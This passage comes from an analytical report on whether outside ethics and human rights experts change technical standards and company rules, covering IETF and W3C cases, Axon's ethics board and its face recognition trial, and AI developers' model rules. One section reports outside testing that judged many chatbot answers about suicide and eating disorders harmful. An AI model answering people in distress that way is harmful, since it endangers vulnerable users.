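In *The Technology We Choose to Create*, Cath examined how engineers received RFC 8280, the human rights guidance she had helped to write. She interviewed 65 people and took part in 14 IETF meetings between 2016 and 2020, five of them in person. About 75 people were active in the research group, roughly a third each from industry, campaign groups and universities, and up to 120 attended its meetings. But engineers rarely used the guidance, and only a few RFCs had a section on human rights when she wrote.

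Cath attributes this to what she calls "protocol non-prescriptiveness", the engineers' belief that they should not dictate how people use their technology. They saw standards as voluntary advice that lets networks work together, and one pointed out that the IETF has no police to enforce them. Requests to design for human rights seemed to them to bring in an outside authority. One engineer associated human rights with the diplomatic speeches of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency.

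The two sides also used the same words differently. Many engineers used "connectivity" to mean that machines could reach each other, and thought more of it was always better, while the advocates meant connections between people. An engineer who liked some of the group's work told Cath that describing parts of a network as "associations", a term from human rights law, would carry no weight at the IETF.

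Cath had an interest in the success of RFC 8280, so her report that engineers made little use of it is credible. Her explanation needs more caution, because an author may prefer to blame the readers' culture over the document. Mueller and Badiei, whom she cites, instead blame the advocates' theory, which they argue oversimplified the relationship between technology and society by expecting protocols to determine whether people enjoy their rights. The IPv6 example counts against a sweeping version of this argument, since a design choice decided what strangers could learn about a laptop's owner. The argument is stronger for freedom of expression, which a government can suppress by arresting the speaker, whatever protocol carried the message.

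Counting the RFCs that include a human rights section can give a misleading measure of the guidance's influence. *Secure Password Ciphersuites for Transport Layer Security (TLS)* (Harkins, 2019) describes a way to secure connections with a password. Its human rights section, which Cath quotes, presents the right to keep and bear arms as an example of a fundamental right and the protocol as a weapon for self-defence. Harkins submitted the document independently, so it did not represent the consensus of an IETF working group, but it would still be counted as a success for the guidance.

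Nick Doty's 2020 doctoral dissertation at Berkeley, *Enacting Privacy in Internet Standards*, studied the same question with a focus on privacy. Doty, who had worked on privacy for W3C, interviewed participants and analyzed mailing lists. The dissertation treats web encryption and Do Not Track, a signal that asks websites not to track a user, as two ways of handing responsibility for privacy from one party to another. Encryption hands it to software, which protects the user without the cooperation of anyone on the route, while Do Not Track depends on the website choosing to obey. This helps to explain why encryption spread and Do Not Track did not.

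Neither researcher compared the same protocol with and without a review. An evaluator could get closer to an answer by checking whether each review led to changes in the text, because the IETF publicly archives successive drafts and its mailing lists.

### Encryption after the 2013 surveillance disclosures

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents about mass surveillance of Internet traffic, leaked by Edward Snowden, a former US National Security Agency contractor. The IETF responded in May 2014 with RFC 7258, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*. Unlike the guidance on privacy and human rights, the RFC records the consensus of the IETF as best current practice. Engineers must be able to explain, if asked, whether mass surveillance is relevant to their protocol and how they have dealt with it. An outside reviewer can therefore raise the issue, and a working group can't easily dismiss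 it.

Many protocols became more private in the following years. New standards encrypted the queries a computer sends to look up a website's address, which anyone on the route could previously read. TLS 1.3, the 2018 version of the protocol that secures web connections, encrypted more of the exchange that sets up a connection. QUIC, a transport protocol that originated at Google, encrypts almost everything by default.

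Engineers would probably have done much of this on their own. The IETF's leaders had opposed government limits on encryption in 1996, and in 2000 the organisation declined to build wiretapping into its standards. Google had made encryption the default for Gmail in 2010. Companies also had commercial reasons to encrypt, since customers won't type card numbers into a connection that others can read. In her thesis, *Changing minds and machines*, Cath concludes that IETF engineers mostly take up human rights issues when their own political commitments are under threat. Mass surveillance threatened a network they had built and wanted people to trust.

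Rights experts still deserve some credit. The privacy guidance of July 2013, whose lead author worked for a campaign group, already listed surveillance as a threat to consider in protocol design. Tschofenig, who co-wrote that guidance, then wrote RFC 7258 with Stephen Farrell, an academic security specialist. The IETF could therefore draw on the advocates' vocabulary, but the Snowden disclosures made the issue urgent. Even RFC 7258 caused a heated argument about whether protocols are political. According to Cath, one engineer calmed it by pointing out that the IETF had followed its normal open process.

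It is harder to establish whether all this improved people's rights. Farzaneh Badii addresses that question in a collection of essays by Farrell, Schneier and colleagues, written ten years after the disclosures, and considers the effect very difficult to measure.

The companies that had to use the protocols sometimes disagreed. Some network operators wanted to keep measuring the traffic they carried, so the QUIC group debated a "spin bit", a visible marker that reveals the delay on a connection. The published standard makes the spin bit optional. Software that uses it must switch it off for at least one in 16 network paths or connections, so that users who refuse it do not stand out. Engineers thus settled a privacy dispute with a binding requirement that an assessor can test.

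A banking industry group lost a similar dispute in 2016, when it asked the TLS working group to keep an older method that lets a company decrypt traffic in its own data centres. The working group refused, because the method also lets anyone who steals one key decrypt traffic recorded earlier. In 2018 ETSI published a variant that allows such decryption, and campaigners urged companies not to use it. Changing one body's standard may not be enough if the companies that lose there can get the rule they want from another body.

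### Do Not Track

In 2011, W3C set up a working group on tracking that included advocates, browser makers and advertising companies. The technical part was simple. A browser would send a one-character signal with each request, and a website that received it would stop tracking the user. But the group could not agree on what the website had to stop. Advertisers wanted to keep collecting data for purposes such as measuring campaigns and limiting how often a person sees the same advertisement. Advocates objected that this would allow most of the tracking to continue.

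In 2012 Microsoft announced that its browser would send the signal by default. Advertisers replied that they would not honour a default signal because it did not express a user's choice. In the summer of 2013 Jonathan Mayer, a computer scientist and lawyer who had helped to develop the signal, left the group, and the main advertising alliance left in September. W3C closed the group in January 2019 without a standard, because too few websites had adopted the signal.

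The advertising companies would have had to give up income voluntarily, and they faced no penalty for refusing. Poor understanding does not explain this failure, since Mayer could write both the code and the legal argument, and everyone in the group knew what tracking was.

A very similar signal has since had more success in California, where companies can face financial penalties for ignoring it. State law lets people opt out of the sale of their personal data, and the attorney general treats the Global Privacy Control, another browser signal, as a valid way to do so. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle a case that partly concerned its failure to act on the signal.

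### Encrypted Media Extensions

Google, Microsoft and Netflix proposed Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) to W3C in 2012. EME is an interface that lets a web page play a film using copy-protection software in the browser. Film studios required such protection, and streaming companies wanted it to work without extra plug-ins.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, joined W3C to oppose the plan. In many countries it can be illegal to break copy protection, even to find a security flaw or to make a film accessible to blind people. When the EFF could not stop the interface, it proposed a compromise under which W3C's members would promise not to sue people who broke the protection for otherwise lawful purposes like these. The proposal left the interface unchanged, so nobody could object that it was technically unworkable.

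W3C's director, Tim Berners-Lee, approved the standard in July 2017 without the promise. The EFF appealed, and W3C held its first member vote on such an appeal. Members voted 108 to 57 in favour of publication, with 20 abstentions. W3C published the standard in September, and the EFF resigned the same day.

The major browsers already supported the interface, so W3C's rejection of it would not have removed copy protection from the web. Berners-Lee argued that it was better to have the system in the open, where W3C could at least make it safer for users. The published text requires browsers to use different identifiers for different websites and to let users clear them. Privacy reviewers and browser engineers both wanted such limits, so the EFF cannot take sole credit for them. The EFF most wanted a promise not to sue, and the companies that might sue had a vote on it.

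### Understanding or the interests of the companies

The companies' interests mattered more in both W3C cases. Advocates had technical knowledge, a formal role and years of discussion, but they could not get companies to act against those interests. At the IETF, encryption succeeded because the companies that controlled browsers and servers wanted it and could introduce it without asking the network operators. The HTTP working group could not agree in 2013 and 2014 to require encryption in the new version of the web's main protocol, but the leading browser makers refused to support that version without it.

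Participants at a workshop on standards and human rights made the same point about corporate power, according to *Private sector leadership in human rights-aligned standard-setting* (2025), a summary from the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies, campaigners and academics. One concern was that a dominant technology company can make a standard unviable by refusing to implement it. Campaigners who succeed in changing a standard's text may therefore achieve very little if such companies don't implement it.

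Understanding matters more when a change costs companies little. Nobody at IBM or Microsoft lost income from temporary addresses, so the main obstacle was that somebody had to notice the problem and propose a fix. Cath's findings about language are most relevant to cases like this, where a reviewer can succeed by explaining a harm in terms the engineers already use. Her interviews can't fully separate lack of understanding from commercial interest, since people may describe a commercial interest as a principle, though one engineer told her plainly that connectivity was about money.

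Outside pressure can also change companies' interests. Stalkers have used small Bluetooth trackers to follow former partners, which brought bad publicity to Apple, the maker of the best-known tracker, the AirTag. In 2023 Apple and Google proposed a common method for warning people about unknown trackers, and the IETF took up the work. Engineers can treat the stalker as an attacker in their threat model, the list of dangers they design against, so they don't need a separate discussion of human rights.

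### Checkpoints at ITU and ETSI

Telecommunications bodies have begun to consider adding some kind of rights review to their procedures. ITU's *Human rights in standards development organizations and other relevant organizations* (2025), a study for a January 2026 meeting of ITU members, compared eight organisations using documents and conversations with their staff and experts. Some technical experts see the language of human rights as "too political", which discourages early discussion. ITU's staff think this usually reflects uncertainty about how to turn a right into an engineering decision, not opposition to rights.

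That diagnosis fits the IETF better than it fits Do Not Track, where the advertisers understood the decision and opposed it. It may also be a diplomatic description of disagreement, since ITU is an organisation of governments. In the same study, ITU reports that some states resist explicit links between standards and human rights, which is political opposition.

ITU also found little evidence that anyone uses the existing guidance, and noted that follow-up is weak and mostly voluntary. These findings are more reliable than the study's praise for good practice, because the organisations had little reason to understate their own success. Some of the praise needs checking. For example, ITU credits the IEEE 7000 series with more than a hundred standards, but the programme behind it had only fifteen projects. The higher figure presumably covers a much wider set of IEEE standards.

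ETSI's staff and board members have worked on a lighter procedure, with three points at which a group would ask whether its standard might affect human rights:

- when members approve the new project
- when the draft is mature
- before publication

If a drafting group answers yes, ETSI would recommend that it consult an expert before going on. As at ISO, consultation is most valuable at the earliest point. But because the group answers the question itself, one that sees rights as too political can answer "no" three times and never consult an expert. ETSI could reduce this risk by requiring a written reason for each "no" and letting outsiders challenge it.

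ETSI's board was due to consider the proposal in late 2025. In July 2026, OHCHR's *Technical Standards and Human Rights* (2026), a presentation to the IRTF's human rights group, still described the process as exploratory. OHCHR also reported that ITU members were discussing draft guidelines that included 15 screening questions and called for a paragraph on human rights in each standard. Such a paragraph could easily become a formality, as the early security sections did, unless somebody outside the group writing the standard reads it.

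The human rights task force of INSTAR (2026), an EU-funded project on international cooperation in digital standards, reviewed a list of priorities that the project had drawn up with TTA, South Korea's telecommunications standards body. For each planned piece of work, the task force described the scope, the main human rights issues and what the drafters should do about them. The recommendations, published in June 2026, can reach drafters before they write a first draft, earlier than most IETF reviews. But INSTAR does not write the standards, so an evaluator will have to check whether the later project proposals contain any of its recommendations.

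### When outside review works better than a seat

A small number of experts can cover more standards by reviewing drafts than by joining working groups. A lawyer with 200 hours a year could review eight drafts if each took her 25 hours, including the discussion afterwards. A seat on a single working group that needs 12 hours a month would take up 144 of those hours. For a campaign group with one specialist, reviewing is the better choice if the problems she finds are technical flaws with a known fix, such as a permanent identifier or an unencrypted field.

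A reviewer is also freer than a member to publish criticism, ask colleagues for help and refuse to endorse a bad compromise. The EFF's experience at W3C shows the risk of membership, because the EFF lost both a vote and an appeal while the standard gained the legitimacy of an open process.

A seat is better than a review if the drafts are secret, or if the group has to negotiate the meaning of a term over several years, as with "tracking". In such a negotiation the wording changes at every meeting, so a review of last month's draft may already be out of date. If companies would lose money by following the text, neither a seat nor a review is likely to be enough, and the expert's time may be better spent on a law or a regulator who can enforce the result.

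When an expert with a seat on a standards body fails to change a rule, there is usually a record, such as a rejected comment or a vote. A review can fail without anyone rejecting it. The authors may thank the reviewer and change nothing, or add a paragraph about human rights while the protocol still sends the same data to the same parties. The quickest check is to ignore that paragraph and compare what the protocol requires before and after the review. If the requirements are identical and no reply explains why, that suggests nobody in the working group had to take the review seriously.

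## Ethics boards and outside experts inside companies

A company that writes its own rules can adopt or drop expert advice quickly. Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons and is the dominant US supplier of police body cameras, followed expert advice in adopting a rule that kept face recognition off its cameras, then later dropped the rule.

### Axon's board and the 2019 rule

Axon set up its AI and Policing Technology Ethics Board in 2018 to advise on new products, with no power to approve or stop them. According to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), the board's eleven members included lawyers, technologists and people with a background in law enforcement. They asked Axon's engineers detailed questions and always got an answer. In return they signed limited non-disclosure agreements, which let them discuss a product once it was public but not one that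 Axon had abandoned. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each of two annual meetings. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, drafted the agendas.

Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates whom Axon invited to join its new ethics board declined, some because of the non-disclosure agreements. In April 2018, 42 organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union, wrote to the board that live face recognition on body cameras was unethical in all circumstances.

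The board reached a narrower conclusion in June 2019. It found face recognition too unreliable for body cameras and less accurate for people of colour, women and young people. It asked Axon to commit not to develop products that match a face to a database, either for its cameras or for its online evidence store. The board did not say whether it could ever accept the technology, but planned to return to the question once it was far more accurate and worked equally well for all groups.

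Axon agreed to this recommendation, according to the Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*, but the company's wording was weaker. Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech* quotes Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, who said the company would not be "commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time". The board had asked Axon to end development, but Smith ruled out only sales. In that sentence, he did not mention the evidence store or set any conditions for lifting the ban.

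The board probably influenced the decision less than the public agreement suggests. Axon had told the board that none of its staff were working on a face matching product, and battery life ruled out scanning faces throughout an officer's shift. Civil rights groups were pressing for the same result. Motorola Solutions, a competitor that the board did not advise, has also kept live identification out of its cameras and cites its own ethical principles. The board did get Axon to take a public position, and it published conditions that outsiders could use to judge the company's later plans.

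In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the members also credit the board with the withdrawal of a new tool for collecting data from social media and the creation of a group of community leaders to comment on products. The withdrawal is the stronger example, because Axon gave up something it had already made.

### The Taser drone and the resignations

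Smith had promoted drones armed with Tasers in his 2019 book *The End of Killing*, which includes a fictional scene of one stopping a shooting at a daycare centre. The board spent more than a year considering a much narrower idea, in which police would use such a drone only when it might keep an officer from firing a gun. In spring 2022 it voted 8 to 4 against even a limited pilot study. Members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible pilot study would need.

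On 2 June 2022, nine days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to be stationed in schools and other public places, along with cameras constantly monitored by AI. The board had never discussed that use. Its chair, the law professor Barry Friedman, told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith to consult the board first (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023). In its operating principles, Axon had promised to discuss with the board any ethically risky technology it was considering, but the principles gave the board no remedy if Axon broke that promise.

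Nine of the twelve members announced their resignation on 6 June. At least one of them must have been in the minority that did not oppose the pilot, which suggests that members objected to being bypassed as well as to the drone itself. Axon halted the project within days, according to the Associated Press' *Company halts plans for Taser drone*. The board's vote had not stopped the announcement. Resigning is a form of pressure an adviser can use only once, but together with public criticism it led to the halt.

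The pause was partial. In 2023 Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots for security forces, and told The Markup that it was still exploring armed drones but had no product for sale. It had also removed the old board's reports from its website, but the Policing Project hosts them on a page titled *Reports of the Axon AI Ethics Board*.

Axon replaced the board in September 2022 with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders. An Axon executive vice president leads the council. In 2023 The Markup found no public reports or operating principles on the company's site, though Axon has since published a year-end report for 2023. The council reviews a limited number of early-stage products each year, according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*, so the company can launch a product the council has not reviewed.

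### Face recognition returns to the cameras

In December 2025, Axon began testing face recognition on body cameras with police in Edmonton, Canada. Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, described the 2019 decision as a pause and the trial as research, not a launch. He said the technology had become much more accurate and that Axon was proceeding with insights from the new council, but he did not mention the old board.

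About 50 officers took part, according to the Associated Press' *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*. The cameras looked for 6,341 people whom police had flagged, for example as violent or as an escape risk, and 724 people with serious warrants. Trained staff reviewed the matches later, so officers did not learn of them on the street. The old board published its conditions in 2019, so anyone can compare the trial with them.

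| What the board wanted in 2019 | The trial in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Equal accuracy across races and other groups | Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle can reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people. |
| Evidence of a real benefit before development | Axon ran the trial to look for benefits. |
| An open, democratic decision with public input | The police commission reviewed the plan in September. The province's privacy commissioner received the assessment on the day of the announcement. |
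| Few false matches when police look for suspects | Axon says it tunes the system to avoid them, even if it misses some people on the list. |
| No storage of the faces scanned | Axon says it discards faces that do not resemble anyone on the list. |
| Limits on use built in by the manufacturer | Each police force sets its own list. |

Axon's safeguards resemble the board's advice on false matches and storage. The board may have influenced the safeguards, but privacy regulators and engineers commonly recommend the same measures. The board treated equal accuracy as a precondition, and Axon's own statement shows that the technology still falls short of it. Axon could reply that only a field test can show how well the technology works, and that a trial in which officers receive no alerts is a cautious way to find out. Friedman accepted the idea of a pilot but objected that this one lacked transparency,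 outside testing and a decision by elected lawmakers.

The old board had intended to judge for itself whether its conditions were met. By 2025 the board no longer existed, and Smith decided the technology was ready for a trial.

The results were still unpublished in spring 2026. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reported that a fault had stopped the matching for a week and that police had asked for a three-week extension. The privacy commissioner's office said it had not approved the trial, and the police replied that they only had to submit an assessment. The chair of the police commission expected a report before any further step.

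Axon still keeps face recognition out of some products. Axon (2026) told investors that its Axon Vision software, which analyses live video from fixed cameras, detects events such as fights and does not identify people. But the old technical obstacles to face recognition are shrinking. In October, Axon (2026) announced a body camera with a better battery and 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models.

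### Google's council and the commercial reasons for asking

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people, who were to meet four times that year to discuss how to apply the company's AI principles. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

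The council therefore changed no rule, and its failure is little evidence of how companies treat advice. It does show the danger of announcing members before anyone has agreed how to choose them. Axon's board handled this better after its first year. The company had picked the initial members, but existing members suggested later ones, and the board ratified them.

Research on AI companies in general suggests that many consult outsiders mainly for business reasons. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared 56 guidance documents with a survey of 130 AI practitioners and interviews with ten of them. The guidance recommends involving stakeholders partly to give affected people more power over decisions, but in practice the main drivers were commercial priorities such as customer value and legal compliance.

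Most of the survey participants came from a paid research platform, so the sample may not represent the industry. Still, practitioners have little reason to make their own projects look more commercial than they are. The finding also fits what happened at Axon. Following the board's advice in 2019 required little of the company, since it had no face matching product to give up. In 2022 the advice conflicted with a project that the chief executive had promoted for years.

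### Stanford's review of research proposals

The best-measured review process comes from a university. *Ethics and Society Review* (Michael Bernstein and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers applying for grants from a Stanford AI programme had to write a statement of their project's risks to society and how they would reduce them. A panel of faculty from several disciplines read the statement and could ask for changes. The researchers received no money until they had completed the process.

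The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the lack of diverse stakeholders in the research plan, possible misuse and unrepresentative data. Of the 26 researchers who answered a survey, 15 (58%) said the review had influenced the design of their project. All 26 were willing to go through it again.

With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval for the 58% runs from 37% to 77%. Non-response adds to the uncertainty. If each answer came from a different project and the review changed none of the projects that didn't answer, the share would be 15 of 41, or 37%. The survey relied on self-report, which is weak evidence of influence, and the people who ran the review also evaluated the review. "Influenced" could mean anything from an extra paragraph to a different dataset.

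The statements would allow a better test. Assessors could compare each project's first and final statements without knowing which was which, and an evaluator could check a year later whether the researchers had kept their commitments. A funder could also introduce the review in some grant programmes before others to provide a comparison group.

### Clinicians and the behaviour of a chatbot

AI developers write another kind of internal rule, a document that describes how a model should respond to users, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. They train and test their models against it, so experts can change the text, the model's behaviour, or both.

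In October 2025 OpenAI reported that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors had helped it improve ChatGPT's answers to people in distress. They wrote ideal answers, rated the model's responses and commented on the company's approach. Around the same time OpenAI revised the Model Spec to say that models should support users' relationships with other people, avoid affirming unfounded beliefs that may be linked to mental distress, and pay attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. OpenAI said the revision made longstanding goals more explicit, so by its own account the change was modest.

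The reported changes in behaviour were much larger. OpenAI compared the new version of its GPT-5 model with earlier models in three ways.

| Subject | Fall in undesired answers in real use, estimated by OpenAI | Fall in undesired answers compared with the older GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | Share of desired answers in OpenAI's automated test, previous and new GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
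| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

The automated test shows the largest improvement. For psychosis and mania, undesired answers fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%. But OpenAI chose difficult conversations for this test and graded the answers with its own software. The clinicians' ratings of about 1,800 answers are the best evidence in the table because the raters had relevant training. These ratings show the smallest improvements, although the comparison was with a different older model.

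OpenAI recruited these clinicians, and their network had helped define a desired answer, so the ratings mainly show that the model had moved closer to the advisers' view. They do not show whether people in distress were better off. The figures also do not separate the clinicians' contribution from other causes. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, which gave the company a strong reason to act regardless of its advisers' views.

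Outside testing can give a different picture. Shortly before OpenAI's report, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a test of GPT-4o and the original GPT-5 using the same 120 prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drug abuse. It judged 43% of GPT-4o's answers harmful, and 53% of GPT-5's. The test did not cover the October update. A company that wants credit for expert advice could let such a group run the same prompts before and after the resulting change.

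Clinicians already had professional criteria for a good response, which ethicists often lack. A psychiatrist can say that an answer to a suicidal user must mention a crisis line and must not describe methods, and an engineer can check both. If an ethicist asks a model to "respect autonomy", the engineer has to decide what to check. OpenAI used clinicians' criteria on a larger scale in *HealthBench* (2025), for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria to grade answers in 5,000 health conversations.

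Clinical criteria still leave room for disagreement. OpenAI reported that its clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases, so the overall judgment was not a testable requirement. Ethicists could reduce the disagreement by writing specific cases, each with an acceptable and an unacceptable answer, and by measuring how often they agree.

### Outside advice on the rules for AI models

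Developers disclosed whom they had consulted on the rules in force at the start of 2026 more readily than what those consultations had changed. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It said it had sought feedback from various outside experts and would probably consult people in law, philosophy, theology and psychology on future versions. It did not link particular passages to the experts' feedback, so outsiders cannot tell what that feedback changed.

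Philosophers had a more visible role as employees. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, was the main author of Anthropic's constitution, and Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, wrote significant parts of it. Like the ethicists behind IEEE 7000, they drafted the text themselves, but unlike outside reviewers, they depend on the company for their salaries.

OpenAI gave more detail about two consultations. In August 2025 it reported that it had asked about 1,000 people around the world to rank answers to sensitive questions, and had compared their preferences with the Model Spec. It listed the resulting proposals, including some it had postponed or declined. That December it added principles for users under 18 after showing a draft to outside experts, including the American Psychological Association. The first consultation is easier to evaluate because OpenAI disclosed which proposals it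 turned down.

Anthropic had earlier tested more directly whether a different text leads to different behaviour. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Saffron Huang and colleagues described how about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. The resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half. The researchers trained one model on each list. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on nine dimensions, such as age and disability, and performed about as well in language and mathematics.

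A developer can train a second model on the text it would have used without the outsiders, which is close to the comparison that evaluators of technical standards usually lack. The participants in this experiment were members of the public, and Anthropic helped run the tests. A company could repeat the experiment with rights experts by training one model on the draft written before their comments and another on the final version, then asking outsiders to test both.

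### Mandate, reply, veto and protection from dismissal

Meta gave its Oversight Board more formal protection than Axon or Google gave their boards. The board's members, who include lawyers, journalists and former politicians, decide whether disputed posts on Meta's platforms should stay up, and recommend changes to the company's content rules.

| | Axon's board, 2018–2022 | Google's council, 2019 | Meta's Oversight Board | Stanford's review |
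|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Advise on AI and policing products | Advise on applying AI principles | Decide on individual posts and recommend rules | Review research proposals |
| Publication of advice | Yes, three reports | Planned | Yes | Feedback goes to the researchers |
| Duty to reply | No, though the board asked for a public reply | None announced | Yes, within 60 days | Yes, to the panel |
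| Veto | No | No | Over individual posts only | Funding waits for the review |
| Protection from dismissal | None in the operating principles | None in practice | A trust pays the members, and cannot remove them for their decisions | Members do not work for the projects they review |

A broad mandate is of little use if the company can bypass the board. Axon's board covered AI and policing technology in general, and its members said that early involvement let them suggest design changes before these became too expensive. Axon still bypassed them when it made its 2022 announcement. A company could prevent this by requiring the board's written opinion before announcing any product in the board's field, or before releasing the development budget, as Stanford did with grants.

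Publication has the clearest link to Axon's decisions. The company took a public position on face recognition when the board published its report. In 2022 the board was only starting to write its report on the drone, so the public did not know about the 8 to 4 vote when Smith announced a more ambitious plan. A board should therefore be free to publish its advice on a fixed date, even if the company is still considering it, and should keep copies on a site the company does not control.

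When a company must reply to advice, outsiders can trace what happened to it. Meta has to respond publicly to the Oversight Board's recommendations, and the board tracks whether the company carries them out. By its own count, Meta has acted on most of them. But a clearer notice to users counts the same as a change to the rules on hate speech, a problem that also affects counts of comments on technical standards.

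The evidence for a veto is weaker. Stanford's panel could hold up funding, and more than half of the researchers who answered said the panel influenced their designs, but nobody compared it with a purely advisory panel. Meta's board can overturn a decision on a post, but the company does not have to change the underlying rule. A veto over products would probably have stopped the Taser drone announcement, but a chief executive who expects such a veto may never set up the board. A delay could be easier to accept, such as an agreement to wait 60 days after a negative opinion and publish the company's reasons before going ahead.

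A company can protect its ethics board's members from dismissal and still not consult them. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct and announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States. The Oversight Board later publicly criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily and departing from its usual procedure. The board's members kept their posts, but the new rules stayed in force.

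A company can write some protection against later reversal into the rule itself. Axon could have put the 2019 conditions into its policy, named an independent laboratory to test whether face recognition worked equally well across groups, and promised to publish the results before any trial with police. Smith could still have reversed the policy in 2025, but only openly, with the test results public.
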